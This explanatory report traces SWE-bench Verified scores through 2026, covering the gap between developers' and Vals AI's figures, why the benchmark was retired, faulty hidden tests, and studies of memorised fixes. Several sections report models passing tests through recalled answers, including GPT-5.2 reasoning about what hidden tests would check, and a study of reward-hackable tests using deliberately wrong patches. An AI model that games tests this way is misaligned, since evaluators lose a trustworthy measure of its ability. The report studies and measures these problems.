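The SWE-bench team keeps two leaderboards. According to the SWE-bench site, the main one accepts any coding system, including systems that make several attempts or review their own patches. The other, Bash Only, compares models using a single scaffold. Vals AI has the fullest independent series of scores. Its final table has 88 entries, nearly all produced with mini-SWE-agent.

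| Model | Developer's score | Vals AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 69.0% | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 69.8% | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | −1.0 |

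In 2025, developers typically reported scores 4 to 7 points higher than Vals AI's. Epoch AI's 68% for GPT-5.1 and the SWE-bench team's 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 were also well below the companies' own figures. By mid-2026 the gap had closed. Vals AI's result for Opus 5 is one point higher than Anthropic's, but that is a difference of five tasks, too small to be meaningful.

There are a few possible reasons for this convergence. Newer models may need less help from a scaffold, and so may do as well with a bare command line as with anything their developers build. A better scaffold also has little left to add near the ceiling, but that can't fully explain the convergence, because Opus 4.8's two scores already matched when it still failed 57 tasks at Vals AI. Differences in settings may have shrunk too. Vals AI says it generally uses each provider's default configuration, but it ran Opus 5 at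 maximum effort (Vals AI, 2026), as Anthropic did. If it tested older models at lower effort, the change in settings would explain some of the convergence, though the published figures don't show how much.

From GPT-5 to Opus 5, the scores reported by developers rose by 21 points, while Vals AI's rose by 28. The developers' figures therefore understate how much models improved that year when tested with the same simple setup.

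Independent results also show the standstill. At Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 76.4% in late 2025, and the best model of February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.8%. The difference is 12 tasks, which is within the margin of error for separate samples. In the SWE-bench team's own run, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly below its predecessor.

The 13-point jump does not. Mythos Preview is missing from Vals AI's table, and among the models that the public could use, scores climbed in smaller steps:

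- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 78.8%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 82.0%
- GPT-5.5: 82.6%
- Claude Opus 4.8: 88.6%
- Claude Fable 5: 95.0%

In Vals AI's results, scores rose 16 points in under four months. That total is larger than Anthropic's jump, but no single step exceeds about six points. The results therefore confirm that scores rose very quickly in the spring of 2026, but they are weaker evidence of a sudden break.

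Other companies soon made jumps too. OpenAI went from 82.6% with GPT-5.5 to 96.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and xAI from 86.6% with Grok 4.5 to 95.6% with Grok 4.6. The Chinese developer Zhipu went from 82.8% with GLM 5.2 to 95.4% with GLM 5.3. By September 2026, ten models from six companies had passed 90%, while 26 of the 88 entries were between 74% and 80%. Better training for long, tool-using work could explain why so many developers left that range within months of each other, but so could wider exposure to the benchmark's public answers, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

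### Which tasks the newer models solved

Vals AI also splits its results by how long OpenAI's reviewers thought each fix would take. Its bands differ from OpenAI's published bands by two tasks, which hardly matters here.

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
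| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 solved 140 more tasks than GPT-5. About 84 of them were in the 15-minute-to-one-hour band, which holds more than half of the benchmark. Success rates rose far more on longer tasks, from 26% to 90% in the one-to-four-hour band, but that band has only 42 tasks and accounted for about 27 of the 140. The overall score therefore rose mostly because of medium-length tasks, and it would have risen more on a benchmark with more long tasks.

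The link between estimated time and success also disappeared. GPT-5 was more than three times as likely to solve a task from the shortest band as one from the one-to-four-hour band. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 45 tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour, so its 18 failures were all on shorter ones. Something other than task length therefore probably explains most of these failures, and faulty tests are an obvious candidate.

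### How far open-weight models trailed

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model. The strongest such models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax. One can measure how far they lagged behind closed models by taking a leading closed model's score at Vals AI and finding the date by which an open-weight model had matched it.

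| Closed model | Score at Vals AI | Open-weight model that matched it | Score at Vals AI | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 69.0% | GLM 4.7 (December 2025) | 69.4% | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 76.4% | GLM 5.1 (April 2026) | 76.4% | 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 95.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (August 2026) | 96.4% | 2 months |

The final row assumes that DeepSeek published this version's weights, as it had with its earlier models, and uses the date in the model's name as the release date. It also measures the delay from Fable 5. Anthropic had reported almost the same score for Mythos Preview in April, and counting from then makes the delay about four months. Two to five months is a fair summary of the delay, with weak evidence that it was shrinking.

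Closed models did better than open ones for most of the benchmark's history, and Vals AI still describes this as a "clear trend" on its page. In the final table, however, DeepSeek's open model is second, ahead of all of OpenAI's models.

The gap in points between open-weight and closed models is harder to measure because it depends heavily on the scaffold. In February 2026 figures from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, which collects published results, Claude Opus 4.5 led the open-weight MiniMax-M2.1 by 3.4 points in SWE-agent, 7.4 in mini-SWE-agent and 8.0 in OpenHands. Vals AI, which also used mini-SWE-agent, found a lead of only 1.6 points. Results from early 2026 could therefore support either the view that open-weight models were almost level or the view that they were clearly behind.

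Cost fell much faster than the gap did. In Vals AI's runs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% at $1.92 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 88.8% at about one cent. At the top of the table, Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task, or about $645 for the whole benchmark, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 cost ten cents, or about $50. The prices companies charge reflect business decisions as well as computing costs. Cheap runs can also be slow: GLM 5.3 Flash scored 92.0% at two cents per task but took over an hour on each, while Claude Opus 5 took less than ten minutes.

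Small models improved as well. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 70.0%. Its successor of the same size, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 86.0%, more than any model from before spring 2026 in Vals AI's table.

### What selection does to the record line

A chart of record scores shows the highest score published to date, and companies decide which scores to publish. It therefore differs from a series in which someone measures the same quantity at regular intervals, and these differences bias the chart in more than one direction.

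Chance raises a maximum. Suppose five companies have equally good models and each runs its model once. If single runs vary with a standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

E[best of 5] ≈ μ + 1.16σ

where μ is the score that all five models would average over many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical σ of 1.5 points, so the record would be about 1.7 points too high. Because a record never comes down, the lucky result stays on the chart until somebody beats it. Averaging five runs, as Anthropic did in 2026, reduces σ to about 0.67 and the expected excess to 0.8 points. That is small next to a rise of more than 60 points, but it is enough to decide who holds the record when the leaders are half a point apart.

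Companies' choice of settings had a larger effect. A developer can try several scaffolds, prompts and effort levels and publish the highest-scoring combination, as OpenAI said it did with GPT-4o. In 2025, companies' scores were 4 to 7 points higher than Vals AI's, which gives a rough idea of the effect of such choices, although some of the gap may come from Vals AI using a scaffold that suited those models badly. The gap had closed by mid-2026, so the late part of the rise looks slower in companies' scores than it was under a fixed setup.

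The record can also be too low because companies can decline to publish their scores. Every new record in the table after February 2026 belongs to Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had stopped publishing its scores. Anthropic's comparison table of June 2026 has no score for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already out when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, scored 96.2% at Vals AI, higher than any score a developer had reported by then. It may well have been the best model on the benchmark for a while without ever appearing in the record.

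Finally, the dates are announcement dates. A company finishes training a model some time before it publishes a score, and may hold the model back for testing or for commercial reasons. The flat stretch from November to April shows that nobody announced a better result, but it is weak evidence that nobody had one. A forecaster could mistake such a pause in announcements for a limit on what models can do.

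### How reporting came to an end

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI became the first developer to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It said that many of the remaining tasks were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers in training. It urged other developers to stop too, and recommended they use SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks from the data company Scale AI.

The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that OpenAI had a possible strategic motive for leaving the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals, especially open-weight ones, look better than they are. The suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI had not held the record since GPT-5. But GPT-5.2 was only 0.6 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 at Vals AI, and OpenAI's evidence of contamination included its own models. The faults OpenAI found would be just as real if it had a commercial interest in leaving.

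After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's score in April, Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News that Verified was now saturated at 93.9%. He added that developers whose models had not reached that level still had room to improve.

Anthropic gradually dropped the benchmark from its reports. In its June 2026 system card, Verified was near the top of the main results table. In July it left Verified out of that table and reported Opus 5's record 96.0% only in a later section on coding tests. The score doesn't appear in the text of the launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. By 1 September, Verified was gone from the coding section too. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that section covers SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal.

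Vals AI's final table has the same date. The company has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models, because scores have saturated. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, citing the approaching ceiling. Epoch AI still shows its results for Verified, but under the label "Flawed". *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites the 97% score as a sign that coding benchmarks are becoming less able to distinguish better code from worse.

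A benchmark can be retired because it is saturated or because it is flawed, and the reason affects how to read its past scores. If Verified was only saturated, the rise to the mid-90s measured real gains in ability until there was nothing left to measure. If OpenAI was right that the benchmark was flawed, scores had already stopped tracking ability at around 80%, and the rise after the standstill needs another explanation.

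Switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, did not slow the rise in scores. OpenAI later noted that the best score on the public part of Pro had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise from 33% to 81% on Verified had taken fifteen months.

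## Faulty tests and task descriptions

As part of its case against SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI argued that the hidden tests often give the wrong result. They can fail a correct patch (a *wrong rejection*), which lowers a model's score, or pass an incorrect one (a *wrong acceptance*), which raises it.

Both errors arise because developers wrote the tests to go with one particular fix. A developer's tests may refer to a function name or error message that she happened to choose in her fix. She also has little reason to test for mistakes she didn't make. This does no harm within the project, where the tests only have to show that her fix works and keeps working, but SWE-bench uses the same tests to judge code written without access to that fix.

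### OpenAI's audit of the hard tasks

In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem that any of them flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which OpenAI believed made them extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or person.

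| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they insist on one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check behavior the issue text doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

Narrow and wide tests both lead to wrong rejections. OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, so an argument declared as `a: str = None` did not appear as a string in the diagram. The developer's fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. If a model solves the problem without creating a function of that name in the same place, Python stops with an import error before running any of the file's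 tests. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks of this kind when they built SWE-bench, but they missed this one, and so did OpenAI's three reviewers in 2024.

The example of a wide test involves `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that solves equations of the form

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

which means finding whole numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The user who reported this gave the example x⁵ ≡ 17² (mod 17). A model can fix the fault by adding the missing zero. However, the developer's pull request closed three issues at once, and it also made the function work when *p* is not a prime number. The task gives the model only the text of the issue about zero, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often made the repair the text describes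 and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

The 138 tasks are not typical of the benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, which was bound to turn up many flawed ones because even a good model will keep failing a task with unfair tests. The 59.4% figure therefore can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI did not review. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed.

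### Why other estimates are lower

Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved. They checked 40 of these for unclear issue texts and overly strict tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

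The two estimates imply similar numbers of hard tasks. At a rate of 35%, a total of 10% (50 tasks) implies about 143 hard tasks, close to OpenAI's 138. The estimates differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers found fault with 59% of the hard tasks and Brand and Denain with 35%. Chance is unlikely to explain this 24-point gap, since the margin of error on 14 out of 40 is about 15 points. Brand and Denain were not lenient either. They aimed for an upper bound, and counted one task as invalid because the issue text mentions only negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes. The number of reviewers probably matters more. Six engineers will notice things that one or two miss, and OpenAI followed up an objection from any one of them. The 2024 review had already shown that competent engineers often disagree about whether a test is fair.

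METR found even fewer errors in a study mainly about whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests. It also showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues (3.7%). METR's main analysis therefore assumes that maintainers would reject every failed patch. Correcting for the 3.7% made little difference to its results.

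This figure and OpenAI's measure different things. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR asked whether they had rejected one. If a model's patch is wrong, METR counts the rejection as correct even when the tests are unfair. METR also counted a patch as correct only if maintainers were willing to merge it, which is a higher bar than fixing the bug. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had merged, so they may well have turned down some working patches from models because of the style of the code. The sample was also small, and METR did not choose it at random. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

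### A check of all 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used AI models to review the whole benchmark. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's issue text and tests, without the gold patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. They checked the method's reliability on tasks that human reviews or earlier results had already shown to be fair or unfair. It flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones.

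They flagged 117 tasks (23%) in SWE-bench Verified, rating 78 as mild cases and 39 as serious. In one task, a Django form field for choosing dates crashes if somebody submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the repaired field to return exactly `0-0-0`, which is not in the issue text. For other invalid dates, the field returns whatever the user submitted, so an engineer who followed the existing behavior would fail the test.

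The 30 best leaderboard submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. The gap was more than 50 points at every level of difficulty, which suggests that the AI reviewer was not just mistaking hard tasks for unfair ones. Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total and raise its score by roughly 7 to 12 points.

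That is probably too generous. When they made Claude loosen the tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed, so some of the loosened tests probably accepted bad patches. But the rate was twice as high on the flagged tasks, which is hard to explain unless many of the original rejections were wrong. On this evidence, OpenAI's count of 82 flawed tasks looks plausible for the benchmark as a whole, and Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10% looks too low.

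### Incorrect patches that pass

Researchers usually look for incorrect patches that passed by running more tests on them. Some of these tests already exist in the project, but the grading software runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full test suite on the passing patches of three coding systems. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, and the systems' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points. One patch changed how Django encodes session data in an old format, but Django's existing decoder for that format could not read the result.

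Existing tests can't reveal mistakes that no developer thought to test for. Wang and colleagues had a language model write new tests that pass with the gold patch and fail with the submitted one, or the reverse. They found such a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one SymPy task, creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off causes an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates are ordinary numbers. One system's patch removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so the program also accepted points that did have them.

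A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue text was unclear on the point where the two patches differed. Combining these results with the projects' own tests, they estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which makes scores 6.4 points too high on average. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, about 31% of passing patches would be wrong and scores would be about 18 points too high. Much of the uncertainty about how many wrong patches pass therefore comes from vague issue texts, and more testing cannot resolve it.

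*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found far fewer errors, identifying 26 tasks with inadequate tests. The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests and checked by hand whenever a patch and the gold patch gave different results. Their main example is a task from the original SWE-bench that is not among the 500. It asks for a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a plotting library, to handle missing data. The original test removes values from both the x and y data. A patch from IBM's system passed this test, but it dropped missing values from each list separately. When only the x data had gaps, the lists no longer matched in length and the patch stopped with an error.

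The same team found a fault in the grading software. The program that reads the test results could not handle test names that spanned multiple lines, so 271 of the 500 tasks had errors in their lists of required tests. Correcting the lists exposed 79 more wrongly accepted solutions, although a few of these overlap with the ones the new tests found. The new tests and corrected lists together lowered the leading scores by 0.6 to 1.4 points and changed the rank of 11 of the 45 systems.

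Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, later took a more aggressive approach in *SWE-ABS*. They had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 submissions. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

| Tests | Passing patches judged wrong | Average points off the score |
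|---|---|---|
| Extra tests from *UTBoost*, on the top 30 submissions | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| All of the projects' own tests, on three systems | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| The projects' tests plus comparison with the gold patch, on the same three systems | 11.0% | 6.4 |
| Adversarial tests from *SWE-ABS*, on the top 30 submissions | 19.8% | 14.6 |

The higher figures depend on a strict standard of correctness. In one Django task, the program has to pass a database password to another program as an environment variable, which must be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five submitted patches do not, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. This is a weakness, but the task was to reorganize the code, and a reviewer could reasonably consider it minor.

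Stronger tests can also wrongly reject valid patches. *SWE-ABS* found that its new tests for 53 tasks were tied to details of the gold patch. It revised those tests, but leaving the tasks out would have reduced the average drop in score from 14.6 points to 11.2. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that a count of tasks with bad tests doesn't show how many valid patches those tests rejected. Brand and Denain point out that a new test only the gold patch can pass makes the task harder or even impossible.

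The 4.5-point loss is the most reliable of the four, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests. The true figure for those three systems is probably somewhat higher, since their patches also contained errors that no existing test would catch. All the patches in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so it's unclear how much of a score above 90% comes from wrongly accepted patches.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. For 14 of the tasks, at least one wrong patch passed the tests. Across 134 leaderboard submissions, the pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on these 14 tasks than on the other 35, after accounting for difficulty.

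This 14.1-point gap is between two groups of tasks and doesn't mean that total scores are 14 points too high. If wrong patches caused the whole gap and 29% of all 500 tasks had weak tests, as 14 of these 49 did, total scores would be about 4 points too high (0.29 × 14.1), which is close to what Wang and colleagues found. But the gap is less certain than Rajan's 2.3-point margin of error suggests, because every submission faced the same 49 tasks. If a few of the 14 tasks with weak tests were easy for other reasons, all 134 results would shift in the same direction.

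For leading systems, the points lost when tests reject correct solutions may largely offset the points gained when tests accept wrong ones. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add about 7 to 12 points to the scores of the top 30 submissions, while the adversarial tests lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. A total score can therefore be roughly right even though the verdicts on many tasks are wrong. This is less reassuring near the top of the scale, because a model can't reach 97% without passing nearly every unfair task.

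### Issue texts that contain the fix

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined the 112 Verified tasks that GPT-4 had passed with the SWE-agent scaffold. For 37 of them, it found the solution in the issue text or in the comments below it, which it called a solution leak. In one SymPy issue, the user had supplied the exact code that the repair needed. The paper also judged 14 other patches incorrect and 11 incomplete. Excluding all 62 lowered the score from 22.4% to 10.0%.

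Models may not have seen some of the 37 solutions. Aleithan and colleagues assumed that models see an issue's comments as well as its text, but in the standard setup a model gets only the text. The published count doesn't separate solutions in the text from those in the comments.

Suggestions in an issue can also mislead a model. Brand and Denain found an issue whose author proposed a particular type of warning that the merged fix did not use. A model that followed the suggestion could therefore fail the hidden tests.

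Brand and Denain argue that tasks with the fix in the issue text are realistic, and they have the better argument on whether to keep them in the benchmark. A model that applies a correct fix from the issue text has removed the bug, so its pass is genuine, unlike those of the 25 incorrect or incomplete patches. Removing those 25 alone would lower the score by 5 points, to 17.4%. But the critics are right that copying a fix is little evidence that a model can find the cause of a bug. This matters for forecasts because they often treat a pass as evidence of that ability.

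### A ceiling near 84%

If OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solved every other task would pass 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. That is roughly the highest score to expect from a model that neither guesses nor remembers what the tests require. In Vals AI's final table, 17 entries score higher.

Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% there, which leaves 15 failures. Even if all 15 were among the 82 flawed tasks, the model must have passed at least 67 of them. The same calculation works for the other estimates:

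| Source of estimate | Flawed tasks | Implied ceiling | Flawed tasks passed at a score of 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 25 to 50 | 90% to 95% | At least 10 to 35 |
| OpenAI | 82 | 83.6% | At least 67 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 117 | 76.6% | At least 102 |

A score of 97% is above the ceiling on every estimate, including the most optimistic one. The ceiling is not a strict limit, because a test that rejects some correct patches will accept others. If a model solves all the sound tasks and passes a share *q* of the flawed ones, its score is

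(418 + 82*q*) / 500

The top 30 submissions in Aggarwal and Hu's study passed 31% of the tasks flagged as unfair. A model with the same pass rate on those tasks could score at most about 89% overall. Scoring 97% requires passing at least 82% of them, so the newest models are passing unfair tasks far more often than those earlier systems did.

The ceiling doesn't fully explain why scores stalled near 80% in the winter of 2025–26. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2, which scored 80.0%, had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks, the model had solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks and had 49 left to solve. Opus 5 solved 85 more tasks than GPT-5.2, so in that case at least 36 of the extra passes must have come from flawed tasks.

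One possible explanation is that newer models reproduce fixes from their training data or find them during a run. In OpenAI's probing, several models reproduced parts of the solutions.

Better guessing may also help models pass faulty tests. A model that studies a project's code closely may choose the same names and messages as the project's maintainers. Aggarwal and Hu's AI reviewers flagged four tasks that human reviewers had rated fair, and nearly all the leading submissions passed them, apparently because they made the choices the tests required. A more thorough model might also fix nearby faults that the issue text doesn't mention, and so pass overly broad tests. Developers may have encouraged both behaviors by training models on similar tasks with similar tests.

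The audit may also have been too harsh. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable. OpenAI selected tasks for the audit that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, so o3 may have solved some of the 82 flawed tasks in a few of those runs.

Results on individual tasks would help separate these explanations. A skilled guesser might come up with `get_annotation` in the Pylint task because the same file has a function named `get_visibility`. In the Django date task, following the existing code leads to the wrong answer, so a model that returns `0-0-0` is more likely to have seen the fix.

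## Memorised and looked-up solutions

A model can pass a task without working out the fix if it has memorised the fix or can look it up. All 500 fixes have been public for years, so a model may reproduce one from its training data, which is what researchers usually mean by contamination. It may also find one during the run, either in project history that postdates the issue or on the web. Testers can prevent lookups by removing that history and blocking web access, but they can do little about what a trained model has already memorised.

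### How fixes reach the training data

Companies that train models on code usually collect recent copies of public repositories. A recent copy of Django contains every past repair that developers haven't since rewritten, so a model can learn the corrected code without seeing the benchmark, the issue or the pull request. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checked The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, and found that it contained all twelve of the benchmark's repositories and 78.9% of the fixes.

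The makers of closed models don't disclose their training data, so Wu and colleagues tested indirectly whether the models had trained on the benchmark's twelve projects. They gave each model the beginning of a distinctive piece of a project's code and checked whether it could supply a rare word that came next. If a model did this far more often than expected by chance, they concluded that it had trained on the project. By this test, every closed model they analyzed had trained on all twelve projects.

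A model doesn't remember everything it has read, and some of what it remembers is harmless. Experienced Django developers also know where Django keeps its login code, so that knowledge is ordinary expertise. Remembering the exact patch is like having the answer key. Between these two cases, a model may know that a certain option exists because it has read the notes to a later release. Methods for detecting recall pick up different kinds of knowledge, which is partly why their results vary widely.

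### Getting models to recite the fix

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. One sign was that GPT-5.2 solved the 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI published details of one, a Django task whose hidden tests use an option called `edit_only` that the issue text doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this option around version 4.1. It then chose to implement the option and wrote that hidden tests would check the new behavior. The model was using information about a later version of Django, which an engineer working on the code at the time could not have had. This is convincing evidence of contamination for one task, but OpenAI doesn't explain how GPT-5.2 solved the other 30, and good guesses may account for some of them.

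To look more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task. GPT-5 had the issue text, the gold patch and the tests, and 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

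Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and reproduced the fix for Django's username bug, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a sentence from the issue, and produced the exact condition that Django's developers had added to a login function. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word.

The Astropy example is weaker evidence of memorisation than the other two. The patch OpenAI printed only deletes lines, and those are the lines Opus quoted. They were in Astropy before the fix, so Opus could have learned them from an old copy of the project. GPT-5 had also told Opus which behavior the fix removed.

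The probing shows that models from all three companies had seen some of the benchmark's material in training, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks produced strong evidence, and a model that reproduces a patch after repeated prompting may not do so when it is only given a bug to fix. OpenAI reports that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but doesn't say by how much.

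*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing count for a different group of models. Human experts split each issue text into pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, starting with the broadest. After each reply, they checked whether it contained details of the solution that the prompt had not revealed. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it produced parts of the actual patch or details of the tests.

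The 65% includes replies that only named the right file or function, which can often be guessed from a bug report. The 18%, or about 90 tasks, is a better estimate of how many answers the models had memorised. Even 18% may be somewhat high, because a competent programmer who has read most of an issue will sometimes write the same short fix as the project's developers.

### Knowing the project rather than the fix

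*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) measures how well models know the projects in SWE-bench by giving them only an issue's text and the project's name, and asking which file needs to change. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 76%. On 245 similar tasks built for the paper from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, the best result was 53%.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that matched the original code. This overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks and 18% on other benchmarks.

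The seven outside projects are also famous and public, so general exposure to open-source code is unlikely to explain the whole gap in naming files. But a model may know Django better than NumPy without having memorised any particular fix, and file names are easier to guess in some projects. The 35% overlap also appeared on original SWE-bench tasks outside the 500. In a normal run, knowing the file mainly saves time, because the model can search the repository for it.

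Chen and colleagues estimated how much this familiarity helps by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issues and consistently renamed each project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered code within files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. The models worked on the disguised version with mini-SWE-agent, and the researchers converted the models' edits back before grading.

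| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

In the three models tested on each change separately, the new names lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own. Rewording the issue made no difference to either GPT model. More than 80% of the extra actions in disguised repositories explored the code. In one Django task, the model took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but it submitted the same patch both times.

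Disguised code might be harder to read, since "ledger" is a poor name for a database query. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after its release. It solved 19 tasks (17.3%) with the disguise and 19 without it. That supports their interpretation, but a loss proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

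The drops also come from runs that scored well below the best results on the benchmark. GPT-5.1's baseline of 44.6% is 25 points lower than Vals AI's result for it with the same scaffold, so Chen and colleagues probably ran it with much less reasoning. Of the three models that attempted all 500 tasks, DeepSeek's had the highest baseline, explored the code most and lost the fewest points. A model that scores 95% may depend on familiar names even less.

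### Repeating a task in separate sessions

A model's patches should vary between attempts if it works out each solution, but not if it remembers one. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 nine of the benchmark's tasks, five times each, in sessions that shared no history. The temperature was zero, and the model saw the issue text but not the repository.

For each of the two Django tasks that OpenAI had used as examples, the login and username fixes, the model's five patches were identical and very close to the gold patch. It produced them in under six seconds on average, without analysing the problem first. For the Astropy task that Opus 4.5 had quoted from, Opus 4.6 reasoned first and wrote five different patches, so Song concluded that it had not memorised the fix. For another Astropy task, its patches were almost identical to each other but unlike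 the gold patch, and Song suggests that it remembered somebody else's solution.

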